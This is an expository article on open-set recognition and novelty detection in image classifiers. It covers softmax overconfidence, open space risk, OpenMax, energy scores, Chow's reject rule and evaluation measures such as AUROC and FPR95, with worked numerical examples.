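# Open-set recognition and novelty detection: how machines notice possibilities they were not built to foresee

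## A fixed list of answers and an input that fits none

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs, such as photographs, into a fixed list of classes. It learns from examples that people have labelled, and it returns a class from the list for every input it receives. Open-set recognition and novelty detection are the branches of machine learning that deal with inputs that belong to no class on the list.

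A classifier trained on photographs of cats and dogs outputs two numbers, one for cat and one for dog, which add up to one. When it is given a photograph of an aeroplane, it has no third number for "neither". *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses this case to show that such a classifier can be both wrong and confident because of how it computes the two numbers.

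### From picture to probability

Most image classifiers are neural networks, which pass a picture through a series of layers, each transforming the numbers from the one before. The second-to-last layer produces a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, called the features of the input. Training adjusts the layers until the features of cats and dogs fall into different regions. The final layer combines the features into one score per class, called a logit.

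Logits can be any size, positive or negative. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by raising the constant e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results.

p(dog) = e^(dog logit) / (e^(cat logit) + e^(dog logit))

Suppose the aeroplane gets a logit of 1 for cat and 4 for dog. Raising e to these powers gives about 2.7 and 54.6, so the probability of dog is 54.6 / 57.3, or 95%. Logits of −9 and −6 would also give 95%, because only the difference between the two matters. A picture that scores poorly on both classes can therefore get as high a probability as a picture that scores well on one.

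Larger networks behave the same way. In *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, Bendale and Boult (2015) worked with networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The networks assigned every picture from an unlisted category to the listed class with the highest softmax value. They labelled rocks as a baseball and an unlisted fish as a hammerhead shark. Their confidence was sometimes lower for such pictures, but not reliably.

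Training only teaches the network to separate cats from dogs, so if an aeroplane shares some of the features that distinguish dogs, the dog logit goes up. *Toward Open Set Recognition* (Scheirer, de Rezende Rocha and colleagues, 2013) describes the geometry for a simpler kind of classifier, which divides the space of possible inputs with a flat plane. It labels everything on one side as a dog, including any raccoon that falls there, however far the input lies from the dogs in the training set.

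A system's hypothesis space is the set of answers it can consider, here {cat, dog}. Softmax spreads all of the probability over that set. This is harmless as long as every test input belongs to a known class, meaning a class on the list with training examples. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) calls the usual form of this premise the closed-world assumption, which is that test inputs come from the same distribution as the training data. Under this assumption, the 95% can be read as saying that the image is probably a dog, given that it is a cat or a dog. An aeroplane is neither, so for an aeroplane the number no longer measures the chance of being right.

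Adding a third class for "anything else" gives only limited help, because somebody has to supply its examples, and Bendale and Boult point out that nobody can train on all possible unknown objects. Li and colleagues tested the idea on a small scale with CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. Their network learned keyboards and porcupines as its known classes, with cups and skyscrapers as the examples of "anything else". The extra class worked mainly for objects similar to those examples. The network did well at rejecting bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but poorly at rejecting hamsters and mice, which are closer to the known classes.

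### Four tasks with overlapping names

Scheirer and colleagues gave the first formal definition of open-set recognition. The system must correctly classify inputs from known classes and reject inputs from classes that appear in neither its list of answers nor its training labels. Their formula includes a penalty, called open space risk, for assigning known labels to inputs far from any training example.

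Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is about where an input came from. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) defines the problem with two distributions: P, which produced the training pictures, and a different one, Q. Test pictures come from a mixture of both, and the task is to decide whether each one came from P, without considering classes.

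Anomaly detection identifies rare inputs. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2020) defines an anomaly as any input x for which p⁺(x) ≤ τ, where p⁺ is the probability density of normal behaviour and τ is a small threshold. An unusual member of the normal population can therefore count as an anomaly.

One-class classification learns a boundary around a single target class and rejects anything outside it. One well-known method encloses the training examples in the smallest possible sphere. Practitioners often use one-class classification for anomaly detection, and Geng, Huang and Chen (2018), in *Recent Advances in Open Set Recognition*, list the two as one task. They also report that one-class classification is a poor substitute for open-set recognition because treating several known classes as one discards the differences between them.

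A constructed case pulls the four apart. An animal shelter has an archive of photographs of its cats, dogs and rabbits, in similar numbers. Staff have labelled the cats and dogs but never the rabbits. The open-set system learns from the labelled pictures. The OOD detector and the anomaly detector both take the whole archive as their reference. The one-class classifier learns only from pictures taken in the small-animal room, where the cats and rabbits live. If each system did its own task perfectly, the results would be these:

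| Input | Open-set recognition | OOD detection | Anomaly detection | One-class classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A shelter rabbit | **Flag** | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| A computer-generated picture of a very ordinary tabby | "Cat" | **Flag** | Accept | Accept |
| A shelter cat of a rare curly-haired breed | "Cat" | Accept | **Flag** | Accept |
| An ordinary shelter dog | "Dog" | Accept | Accept | **Flag** |

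A flag is a detector's output marking an input as outside what the system was trained on, and the table shows how much its meaning depends on the task. By definition, an OOD detector should flag the tabby because the picture comes from a different source, but if it looks exactly like the shelter's own pictures, the detector has no way to tell them apart.

In practice, the categories in the table overlap. Yang and colleagues note that most work on OOD detection looks only for new classes, which makes it the same problem as open-set recognition. According to *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* (2024), the main difference is in how researchers build their tests. An open-set test typically splits one dataset by class, for example by training on six of the ten handwritten digits and holding back the other four. An OOD test treats one whole dataset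 as known and a different dataset as unknown. The two fields also differ in principle about training on sample outliers. Open-set researchers discourage it, whereas some OOD methods rely on it, as Barcina-Blanco, Lobo and colleagues explain in *Managing the unknown* (2023).

The term "novelty detection" is used even more loosely. Yang and colleagues use it to mean finding inputs that fit no training category, without having to sort the rest into their categories, usually with the aim of learning from the new inputs. Ruff and colleagues strictly define a novelty as belonging to a normal population that is changing. If cats are the norm, a dog is an anomaly and a new breed of cat is a novelty. They then drop the distinction because the detection methods are essentially the same.

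### New things and old things in new forms

An input can differ from the training pictures in what it is, as an aeroplane does, or only in how it looks. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a classifier that learned to recognise dogs from pictures taken on grass and then receives a dog in a raincoat against a dark background. This is covariate shift, in which the same classes appear in a changed form. Receiving a fox would be semantic shift, in which a new class appears.

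Researchers agree less on the formal definitions than on the examples. If X is the picture and Y is its label, covariate shift changes P(X), the distribution of pictures, while the right label for any given picture stays the same. For semantic shift, Yang and colleagues require a change in P(Y), the distribution of labels, while Tamang and colleagues require a change in P(Y|X), the relation between picture and label. A change in P(Y) is a broader condition than the arrival of a new class, because it would also occur if a shelter began taking in more dogs but no new kinds of animal.

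The two shifts can also occur together, as in a pencil drawing of a fox. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats them as independent axes. The two shifts usually call for opposite responses. The classifier should still answer "dog" for the dog in the raincoat, and a detector that rejects that image makes the classifier less useful. For the fox, the system should not give any answer from the list. Yang and colleagues allow exceptions, such as medical imaging, where designers may want the system to refuse anything that departs from the training conditions.

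Researchers call a new class near out-of-distribution (OOD) when it resembles the known ones, as a fox resembles a dog, and far OOD when it is very different, like the aeroplane. A detector's performance on one is a poor guide to its performance on the other.

### A score and a threshold

Nearly all detectors have the same two parts. A scoring function assigns each input a number, and a threshold turns that number into a decision. Let a high score mean "novel". (Many papers reverse the scale, which changes nothing of substance.) Suppose a detector gives these scores to ten pictures:

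| Pictures | Novelty scores |
|---|---|
| Five cats and dogs | 0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.35, 0.60 |
| Five pictures from unseen classes | 0.30, 0.50, 0.70, 0.80, 0.90 |

With the threshold at 0.40, the detector flags four of the five unseen pictures but also wrongly flags one known picture. At 0.65, it no longer flags the known picture, but it catches only three unseen ones. Results at any single threshold show only part of the detector's performance, so researchers report measures that summarize it across thresholds.

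The most common measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the share of unseen inputs correctly flagged against the share of known inputs wrongly flagged at every threshold. It equals the probability that a random unseen input scores as more novel than a random known one. The five unseen and five known pictures make 5 × 5 = 25 pairs. The unseen picture at 0.30 scores higher than three known pictures, the one at 0.50 scores higher than four, and the other three score higher than all five. The unseen picture therefore scores higher in 3 + 4 + 5 + 5 + 5 = 22 of the 25 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.88, compared with 0.5 expected by chance.

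FPR95 is the share of unseen inputs that the detector wrongly accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of known inputs, so a lower value is better. FPR stands for false positive rate, where "known" counts as the positive result. With five known pictures, accepting at least 95% means accepting all five, so the threshold has to be just above 0.60. Two of the five unseen pictures, at 0.30 and 0.50, fall below that threshold, so FPR95 is 2/5, or 40%.

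So a detector with a respectable AUROC of 0.88 can let through two in five unseen inputs. AUROC and FPR95 also respond differently to a few awkward cases. If the known picture at 0.60 had scored 0.95 instead, AUROC would fall to 19/25, or 0.76, while FPR95 would jump to 100%. Real tests use far more pictures, so one outlier cannot change the results that much, but a group of outliers making up more than 5% of the known inputs can.

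Neither measure reflects how common unseen inputs are. If 100 of 10,000 inputs come from unseen classes, a detector with an FPR95 of 40%, set at that threshold, correctly flags 60 of the 100. It also flags 5% of the 9,900 known inputs, which is 495 false alarms, so only about one flag in nine is correct.

### What "unforeseen" means for a machine

A possibility can be unforeseen because the designers never thought of it, because the training data contain no example of it, or because the system has no output that expresses it. Any of these can occur without the others. The shelter's staff knew all about rabbits and had photographs of them, yet a cat–dog classifier cannot output "rabbit". Another classifier might have a class for pangolins but no picture of one. Geng and colleagues partly capture these differences by separating classes that lack training examples but come with some description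 from classes about which the system has no information. Hypothesis space, as defined above, concerns what a system can consider and express, regardless of what its designers knew. It is a separate question whether any of this matches what decision theorists call unawareness, which means not having a possibility in mind at all.

The practical question for all of these methods is how reliably learned systems notice that the truth lies outside their hypothesis space. Boult, Cruz and colleagues (2019) surveyed the work to that date in *Learning and the Unknown* and judged the available techniques "genuinely insufficient for handling unknown inputs", especially in deep networks. Six years later, Li and colleagues went further and argued that the standard detectors had been measuring something other than whether an input is unknown.

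## Open-set recognition defined by open space risk

A system that rejects inputs needs a rule for when to do so. It has no examples of unseen classes, so Scheirer and colleagues based their definition of open-set recognition on where the training examples lie. They call the region far from all known data "open space", and a classifier has no good basis for assigning a label there.

### The ratio and the objective

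Take a single class, dogs. A picture with d features is a point in d-dimensional space. The function f equals 1 where the classifier answers "dog" and 0 everywhere else. Let S be a large ball that contains the training dogs and O, the open space that the classifier labels "dog". The open space risk is then

R_O(f) = ∫_O f(x) dx / ∫_S f(x) dx

The top integral is the volume of open space labelled "dog", and the bottom one is the total volume labelled "dog". The ratio is therefore the share of the "dog" region that lies far from the training data.

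Scheirer and colleagues use volume in place of probability. They would like to treat all labels as equally likely throughout open space, since there is no reason to favour one over another. But a constant probability density over an infinite space cannot integrate to one, so they compare volumes inside a ball.

The open-set problem is to find the function f, from some allowed family, that minimises

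R_O(f) + λ · R_E(f)

where R_E is the error on the training data and λ sets how heavily that error counts. The choice of family matters a great deal. A classifier that accepted a tiny dot around each training dog and nothing else would have no training error and almost no open space risk, yet it would reject nearly every new dog. The formula alone does not rule this out.

### Bounded and unbounded regions in the plane

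Suppose each picture is a point in a plane. The training pictures of dogs fill the upper half of a circle of radius 1, those of cats fill the lower half, and everything outside the circle is open space. A linear classifier separates dogs from cats with a horizontal line through the centre and labels everything above the line "dog".

If S is a circle of radius 10, the accepted half has an area of about 157, of which only 1.57 lies near the dogs, so the open space risk is 99%. With a radius of 100 it is 99.99%. For a radius of r it is 1 − (1/r)², which approaches 1 as S grows. A classifier that accepts only a half-circle of radius 1.2 has a risk of 1 − 1/1.44, or 31%, however large S becomes.

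Softmax still leaves the region labelled dog unbounded. If the two logits are linear functions of position in the plane, the points where the dog logit is larger form a half-plane. Requiring a dog probability of at least 95% means the dog logit must exceed the cat logit by at least about 2.94, which shifts the boundary line but still leaves a half-plane. With more classes, one logit eventually outgrows the others in almost every direction, so the largest softmax probability approaches 1 far from all the data.

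Scheirer and colleagues' first remedy, the 1-vs-set machine, adds a second line parallel to the first and accepts only the strip between them. This excludes a great deal of open space, though the strip is still unbounded lengthwise. They describe the strip's risk as zero for a very large ball, but they divide the strip by the whole ball, while their definition requires dividing by the accepted region. A strip of width 1 covers only 0.6% of a circle of radius 100, yet about 99% of the strip is far from the dogs.

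The strip was still an improvement in practice. In one experiment, Scheirer and colleagues trained each classifier on one target class and five others, then tested it against 87 non-target classes from a different photograph collection. They scored it by F-measure, which combines the share of acceptances that are correct with the share of targets found. Plain accuracy would mislead, because a classifier that finds one target in 100 and rejects all of 100,000 other pictures is 99.9% accurate. On each of its 25 best classes, the two-sided machine beat the ordinary linear classifier trained on the same pictures.

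### How open a test is

Scheirer and colleagues also proposed a measure of how much of a test lies outside the training classes:

openness = 1 − √(2 × training classes / (testing classes + target classes))

Target classes are the ones the system has to identify. If a system is trained on 10 classes, has to identify those same 10, and is tested on 30, openness is 1 − √(20/40), or about 0.29. Openness would be 0.90 with 1,990 testing classes, and it is 0 when the training, testing and target classes are the same.

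Geng and colleagues found that the formula can give a negative result, such as 1 − √(20/18) for 3 target classes, 10 training classes and 15 testing classes. They replaced the number of target classes with the number of training classes, which gives 0.11 here and leaves the first example unchanged. Both versions only count classes, so a test with 20 unseen breeds of dog is exactly as open as one with 20 unseen kinds of vehicle, although the first is likely to be much harder. Neither version can be calculated outside an experiment, because nobody knows how many classes will turn up.

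### OpenMax step by step

Bendale and Boult applied the idea to deep networks with OpenMax, which replaces softmax in an already trained network and adds a score for "unknown".

OpenMax first computes a typical response for each class. It records the full list of logits for every training picture that the network classifies correctly, then averages these lists within each class. The average for hammerhead sharks has a high value for hammerheads, fairly high values for other sharks, and a low value for baseballs.

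OpenMax then measures how far each correctly classified training picture lies from its class average and keeps the largest distances, 20 per class in the main experiments. To these it fits a Weibull distribution, a curve that extreme value theory supplies for the behaviour of the largest or smallest values in a sample. The fitted curve turns a distance D into a probability of being an outlier:

F(D) = 1 − e^(−((D − τ)/λ)^κ)

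Here τ is the distance at which the curve starts, and F is 0 below it. λ sets the curve's scale (it is unrelated to the λ in the objective above), and κ sets its shape. Using the largest distances concentrates the fit on the edge of the class, where the rejection boundary has to lie.

For a new picture, OpenMax takes the α classes with the highest logits, usually ten, and reduces each logit according to how far the picture lies from that class's average. The class in rank i keeps a share of 1 − ((α − i)/α) × F. The amounts removed add up to the logit for "unknown". OpenMax finally applies softmax to all the revised logits, and it rejects the picture if "unknown" wins or if the winning probability is below a threshold. (The printed algorithm has the exponential term where F should be, which would penalise pictures close to the average. The accompanying text describes the version given here.)

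Suppose a ten-class network gives an aeroplane a logit of 4 for dog, 1 for cat and 0 for each of the other eight classes. For dogs, let τ = 5, λ = 2 and κ = 2, and suppose the aeroplane is at distance 9 from the dog average. Then F for dogs is 1 − e^(−4), or about 0.98. Let F for cats be 0.90.

| Class | Logit | Softmax | Share kept | Revised logit | OpenMax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 4 | 84% | 1 − 0.9 × 0.98 = 0.12 | 0.47 | 2% |
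| Cat | 1 | 4% | 1 − 0.8 × 0.90 = 0.28 | 0.28 | 2% |
| Eight others together | 0 each | 12% | – | 0 each | 10% |
| Unknown | – | – | – | 3.53 + 0.72 = 4.25 | 87% |

An image of an ordinary dog with the same logits, at distance 4 from the dog average, would keep its full dog logit. Even if OpenMax reduced the cat logit as much as it could, "dog" would still have the highest probability, at 83%.

Bendale and Boult tested OpenMax on a network that knew 1,000 ImageNet categories. The test set had 50,000 pictures from those categories, 15,000 from 360 other categories and 15,000 "fooling" images, which look like nothing in particular to people but get confident labels from networks. OpenMax handled 3,450 more of the 80,000 images correctly than softmax with its best threshold, a gain of 4.3 percentage points. That figure combines results on unseen categories with results on fooling images, which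 OpenMax was especially good at rejecting. Bendale and Boult also suggest tuning the method's settings on a sample of unknown pictures, so it needs some in advance.

### What later methods change

In *COSTARR*, Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025) judge that OpenMax does little better in experiments than a good ordinary classifier. Their own method starts from how a network computes a logit, which is by multiplying each feature by a weight for the class and adding up the products. Many weights are close to zero, so features that matter only for other classes barely affect the dog logit. An aeroplane may show unusual activity in those features.

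COSTARR therefore joins two lists, the raw features and the same features multiplied by the winning class's weights. It compares the direction of the joined list with the average for that class, then multiplies the similarity by a rescaled logit. For one ImageNet class, the average logit was 8.96 for known pictures and 8.14 for unseen ones that the network mistook for that class. The average COSTARR scores were 0.65 and 0.37, a proportionally much wider gap.

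Rabinowitz and colleagues measured combined accuracy on known and unseen pictures across five networks, using a threshold they had set beforehand on separate pictures. On NINCO, a collection built to contain no ImageNet classes, COSTARR beat PostMax, the previous best method, by 0.1 to 7 percentage points. The 7-point gain came on the oldest network, where PostMax did worse than plain softmax and COSTARR beat softmax by less than 2 points.

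COSTARR does not satisfy the 2013 definition in its own feature space. It measures similarity by direction, so multiplying every feature by ten leaves the similarity unchanged and generally raises the leading logit. As a result, the region it accepts is unbounded. Bendale and Boult had already warned that measuring distance by angle alone does not limit open space. Real photographs may never produce such extreme features, and COSTARR's results suggest that a good measure of resemblance matters more for real photographs than a formal bound.

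van den Bergh, Bisgin and colleagues (2026), in *Circumventing Magnitude Collapse via Modular Two-Stage Open-Set Recognition*, treat training and scoring as separate stages and test combinations of the two. Their best combination trains the network with one extra class for sample outliers, then applies a scoring method, such as PostMax, that uses the overall size of the features. On the hardest of three ImageNet tests they report a gain of 8.3 percentage points for this approach, without naming the measure beside the figure.

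Other ways of training on outliers did worse. Some methods shrink the features of sample outliers towards zero, and when those outliers resemble a known class, the features of that class shrink too. Van den Bergh and colleagues call this magnitude collapse. They reproduced it with handwritten digits by using outliers that looked like 1s and 9s. Two such methods had appeared to work very well on small photographs, but in the digit test the share of 1s they accepted and correctly classified fell to between 58% and 89%, while the share for digits without lookalikes stayed above 96%.

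The success of the extra class may be compatible with the earlier test by Li and colleagues, despite the apparent conflict. In that test, such a class helped mainly with objects similar to its examples. The hardest ImageNet test draws its known, outlier and unseen classes from similar categories, so the sample outliers probably represent the unseen ones well.

### Whether the definition captures the problem

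"Far" only has meaning given a space and a way of measuring distance in it, and the 2013 definition specifies neither. Suppose a system describes animals by weight and ear length. If the units are kilograms and centimetres, an animal 5 kg heavier than a training dog is nearer to it than one with ears 10 cm longer. If weight is in grams instead, the first difference becomes 5,000 and the animal with longer ears is nearer.

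Bendale and Boult respond by choosing a space in which unknown inputs become outliers. Some altered pictures match a training picture almost pixel for pixel, yet their logits are far from the average for the class the network assigns. Measuring distance between logits therefore works better than measuring it between pixels, but it also limits what OpenMax can guarantee, because their proof that it controls open space risk applies only to distances between lists of logits. If the network gives an unlisted fish nearly the same logits as a hammerhead, the two are close together in that space, however different the photographs are.

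Measuring risk by volume causes a further problem in high dimensions. If the training dogs fill a ball and a classifier accepts a ball with a radius 1% larger, the extra ring makes up 2% of the accepted area in two dimensions. In 1,000 dimensions, the number of logits in an ImageNet network, the extra shell makes up 1 − (1/1.01)^1000 of the accepted volume, or 99.995%. By this ratio, a classifier that fits its data almost perfectly is about as risky as one that accepts half of all space.

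Scheirer and colleagues call the ratio only one theoretical possibility, and their machine never calculates it. The quantity it minimises consists mainly of w + 1/w, where w is the width of the strip divided by the width needed to hold the training dogs. This sum equals 2 when the strip fits exactly and 2.5 when it is twice or half as wide. The 1/w term penalises narrow strips, which rules out the memorising solution described earlier. The substitute is easy to compute in any number of dimensions, but it doesn't measure how much of the accepted region is far from the data. Weighting volume by where unseen inputs are likely to appear would be closer to the original aim, but it requires assumptions about unseen classes.

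The most damaging case for the definition is an unseen class inside the accepted region. If wolves fall among the dogs in feature space, a classifier that labels every wolf "dog" can have an open space risk of zero. Scheirer and colleagues considered defining open space as everything outside the true region for dogs, which would include the wolves. They rejected this because finding that region is the recognition problem itself. Their definition instead limits how far a label can extend beyond the evidence for it. Van den Bergh and colleagues point out that no scoring method can separate known and unseen classes whose features overlap.

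Bendale and Boult report that OpenMax is unlikely to reject unseen classes that are only fine variants of known ones, such as another species of shark. Images of these variants sometimes produce the usual pattern of logits at a lower overall level, so OpenMax keeps a threshold on the winning probability as well as a score for "unknown".

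## Uncertainty about the label

OpenMax keeps a threshold on the winning probability, a method older than open-set recognition. In 1970, Chow worked out when to use such a threshold for a problem in which one of the listed answers is always right. For example, a blurred photograph of a small furry animal may get 50% for cat and 50% for dog, and one of those labels is correct. Neither label is right for the aeroplane in the earlier example, yet the network gives 95% to dog. A detector that treats doubt between labels as a sign of novelty would therefore reject the blurred animal and accept the aeroplane. Li and colleagues base their criticism on this mismatch.

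### Chow's rule

Suppose a correct answer costs nothing, a wrong one costs 1, and declining to answer costs c. If the most probable label has probability p, answering costs 1 − p on average, so declining is cheaper whenever 1 − p exceeds c. Chow's rule follows directly:

answer with the most probable label if p > 1 − c; otherwise decline

*Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives the rule in this form for any number of classes and lets c vary between inputs. Only the ratio of the costs matters. If mislabelling an animal costs the shelter $10 and asking staff costs $2, c is 0.2 and the threshold is 80%. With two classes, the system answers "dog" when the probability of dog is above 80%, "cat" when it is below 20%, and declines to answer in between. As *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out, the answer is the same at 88% as at 96%,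 so a system can follow the rule without estimating probabilities exactly.

Chow's rule needs probability estimates that fall on the correct side of its threshold, and it performs poorly when they are far off. According to *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010), Chow assumed complete knowledge of how common each class is and how probable each one is for a given input.

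The rule also needs a complete list, because a softmax output of p leaves a 1 − p chance of being wrong only if the right answer is on the list. Let u be the probability that the picture shows neither a cat nor a dog. The chance that "dog" is right is then

(1 − u) × p(dog, given cat or dog)

For a softmax output of 95%, any u above about 16% brings this product below 80%, and the shelter's system should decline. Chow's method of weighing errors against abstentions still holds, but an ordinary classifier has no estimate of u and in effect sets it to zero. Such a system abstains when no listed label is far enough ahead of the others, so its abstention doesn't show whether the list is complete. The same ambiguity arises when language models decline to answer.

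### Three scores from the same logits

The simplest detectors compute a single number from the logits f₁, …, f_K of the K classes and flag an input if that number is low.

- Maximum softmax probability: the largest value of e^(f_k) / (e^(f₁) + … + e^(f_K))
- Maximum logit: the largest f_k
- Negative energy: log(e^(f₁) + … + e^(f_K))

Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed the last of these. The name comes from physics, where states of low energy are the probable ones, so a high negative energy is meant to indicate a familiar input. (Their general formula has a temperature setting, which is 1 here.)

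The logits in this table are invented. The aeroplane has the same values as before, 1 and 4, and the clear dog has higher values with the same gap of 3.

| Picture | Cat logit | Dog logit | Maximum softmax | Maximum logit | Negative energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear photograph of a dog | 7 | 10 | 95% | 10 | 10.05 |
| Aeroplane | 1 | 4 | 95% | 4 | 4.05 |
| Blurred animal | 9 | 9 | 50% | 9 | 9.69 |

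Softmax cannot separate the dog from the aeroplane at any threshold. The other two scores can, with a threshold of 7 for instance, and they also accept the blurred animal, which does belong to a known class. Liu and colleagues derive the relation between the three:

log(maximum softmax) = maximum logit − negative energy

The right-hand side is −0.05 for both the dog and the aeroplane. The subtraction removes the overall level of the logits, which is the only thing that distinguishes the two pictures. Negative energy exceeds the maximum logit by at most log K (0.69 for two classes and 6.9 for a thousand), so the two scores usually rank inputs similarly.

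In one real example, a network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, gave a softmax confidence of 1.0 to a familiar picture and 0.99 to a picture of a house number. Their negative energies were 11.19 and 7.11. Across six collections of unfamiliar images, using energy instead of softmax reduced the average FPR95 from 51% to 33%. Average AUROC rose only from 0.909 to 0.919, and it fell on two of the six collections.

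Liu and colleagues argue that energy can detect unfamiliar inputs because training lowers it for inputs like the training data, so that it tracks how probable an input is. The usual training objective does not guarantee this. Adding 5 to every logit leaves the softmax output, and therefore the objective, unchanged, but changes the energy by 5. Researchers therefore need to check by experiment whether known inputs end up with higher logits than unseen ones.

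### Noise and disagreement

Another approach is to average the predicted probabilities of an ensemble, a set of networks trained separately on the same task, usually from different random starting points. A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over possible weight settings instead of one fixed setting. Training updates the distribution, and the prediction averages over all settings, weighted by their probability. Exact averaging is infeasible for large networks, so practitioners average over a sample of settings. One way to get a sample is dropout, which switches off random parts of the network on each pass.

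Having several predictions makes it possible to split the uncertainty in two. Entropy measures how spread out a set of probabilities is. For two labels it is 0 bits when one label has all the probability and 1 bit when each has half. For any ensemble,

entropy of the average prediction = average entropy of the members + disagreement

Suppose two networks each assign a 50% probability that the blurred animal is a dog. The average prediction has an entropy of 1 bit, and so does each network's prediction, so disagreement is zero. The uncertainty comes from noise in the data. The picture does not contain enough detail, so more training pictures would not help. Now suppose that for another picture, one network assigns dog a probability of 99% and the other 1%. The average is again 50%, with an entropy of 1 bit, but each network's prediction has an entropy of only 0.08 bits. The remaining 0.92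 bits are disagreement, which arises when the training data allow more than one way of classifying the picture, and which more data could resolve. Researchers call uncertainty from noise aleatoric and uncertainty from disagreement epistemic.

Disagreement between networks is the more promising sign of an unseen class, since networks that agree near the training data may differ elsewhere. But networks trained only to tell cats from dogs can disagree only about which of the two a picture shows. If they have all learned to associate dogs with some feature that aeroplanes share, they will all label an aeroplane "dog" with, say, 95% confidence, and disagreement will be zero.

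### Confidence far from the data

Linear logits lead to near-certainty far from the data, as the discussion of open space showed. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves the same for a large family of deep networks. ReLU is the function max(0, t), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, and many image classifiers apply it after each layer. In the networks the proof covers, for almost any input x, the softmax probability of some class approaches 1 as every number in x is multiplied by a growing factor α.

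The proof relies on ReLU being made of two straight pieces. A network built from ReLUs and linear layers therefore divides the input space into finitely many regions with flat sides, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input. Multiplying x by α moves it outwards along a straight line. Because the regions are convex, the line cannot leave one and return, and because there are finitely many, it must eventually enter one that it never leaves. From there, each logit changes at a constant rate, so the logit with the highest rate eventually exceeds the others by a margin that grows without limit.

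Suppose that in this last region the dog logit is 0.3α + 1 and the cat logit is 0.1α + 2, so the gap between them is 0.2α − 1. At α = 5 the logits are equal and each class gets 50%. The probability of dog is 95% at α = 20 and 99.99% at α = 50. The theorem requires that no two classes have logits that change at the same rate in the region, which Hein and colleagues consider a very weak condition.

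Dividing all the logits by a constant, a common correction for overconfidence, only delays the effect. An option to reject low-confidence inputs doesn't help either, as Hein and colleagues note. The maximum logit and the negative energy have the same problem. If at least one logit keeps rising, both scores rise without limit and mark the input as highly familiar. In an ensemble, each member's probability for some class approaches 1, so the part of the uncertainty attributed to noise disappears. The part attributed to disagreement remains only if the members predict different classes.

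The theorem does not apply directly to photographs, because pixel values have a fixed range, which limits how large α can be. Hein and colleagues still found overconfident predictions for scaled inputs that they had forced back into that range. They also show that a radial basis function network avoids high confidence far from the training data. Each training example's contribution to the logits fades with distance, so all the logits approach zero and each of K classes gets a probability near 1/K.

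One proposed change to the training of ReLU networks penalises confidence on images of noise and on versions of them slightly altered to mislead the network as much as possible. An ordinary network trained on handwritten digits classified grey photographs of animals and vehicles as digits with up to 99.6% confidence. With the new training, average confidence on these photographs was close to 10%, the minimum for ten classes, although the training included no such photographs. Both networks remained confident about handwritten letters that look like digits.

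### Better classifiers as better detectors

In practice, unseen classes are more like those letters than like inputs scaled towards infinity. In *Open-Set Recognition*, Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021) asked how well an ordinary classifier could detect unseen classes if it was simply good at classifying known ones. They trained a small network in three ways on standard image collections, each time withholding some classes for testing, and compared its accuracy on the known classes with its AUROC for detecting the withheld ones. The correlation between the two was 0.95, where 1 would mean a perfect linear relationship.

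They repeated the comparison with existing ImageNet networks of many designs. For unseen classes, they chose 1,000 categories close to the known ones in ImageNet's tree of concepts and 1,000 distant ones. The correlation was 0.88 for the close categories and 0.63 for the distant ones. The choice of categories mattered far more than their number. AUROC fell by 5 to 6 points when close categories replaced distant ones, but only by about 0.6 when the number of unseen classes rose from 1,000 to 10,000. This supports the complaint that openness depends on the number of classes and ignores their difficulty.

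Vaze and colleagues offer an explanation based on the size of the features. During training, the network produces increasingly large features for known classes, but keeps them small for difficult pictures, where a confident mistake would add heavily to the training loss. Pictures from unseen classes also tend to get small features. Vaze and colleagues therefore prefer the maximum logit to softmax, which cancels most of the information about size. Their explanation implies that the score detects unseen classes to the extent that the network processes them like difficult examples of known ones.

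They then improved the ordinary classifier with longer training, more varied alterations of the training pictures and other standard techniques. The hardest of their six small benchmarks was TinyImageNet, with 20 known and 180 unseen classes. Earlier papers had reported an AUROC there of 0.577 for plain softmax and 0.576 for OpenMax, but those softmax models were trained for only 30 passes through the data. Training for 100 passes raised the softmax AUROC to 0.689, switching to the maximum logit raised it to 0.696, and the full set of improvements raised it to 0.830. An ensemble of five networks reached 0.840.

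With these improvements, the ordinary classifier scored an average of 15.6 points above the published softmax baseline across the six benchmarks and beat the best previous result on four of them. When Vaze and colleagues made the same improvements to a leading specialised method, its average differed from the ordinary classifier's by 0.03 points. Much of the progress earlier papers reported therefore came from comparing new methods with a poorly trained classifier.

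Later work supports parts of this account. *A Benchmark Protocol and Fairness Analysis Towards Open-Set EEG Seizure Type Classification* (2026) describes a model that sorts recordings of brain activity into three seizure types with 55% to 74% accuracy. In detecting unseen types, the energy score reached an AUROC of 0.642 and the softmax score reached 0.551. The paper attributes these weak results partly to the weak classifier.

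The link between accuracy and detection is less certain on large image collections. In *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, Vaze and Han, later working with Hongjun Wang, found that the two were positively related on small datasets but inversely related on large ones. They compared training methods, whereas the 2021 ImageNet test compared network designs, which may explain the different results.

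The maximum logit's advantage also shrank. Softmax, maximum logit and energy all scored about 0.80 on the easier set of unseen ImageNet categories and 0.75 on the harder one. The maximum logit did better than softmax, 0.867 against 0.805, at flagging artistic renderings of known classes, but a classifier should usually still try to label those images.

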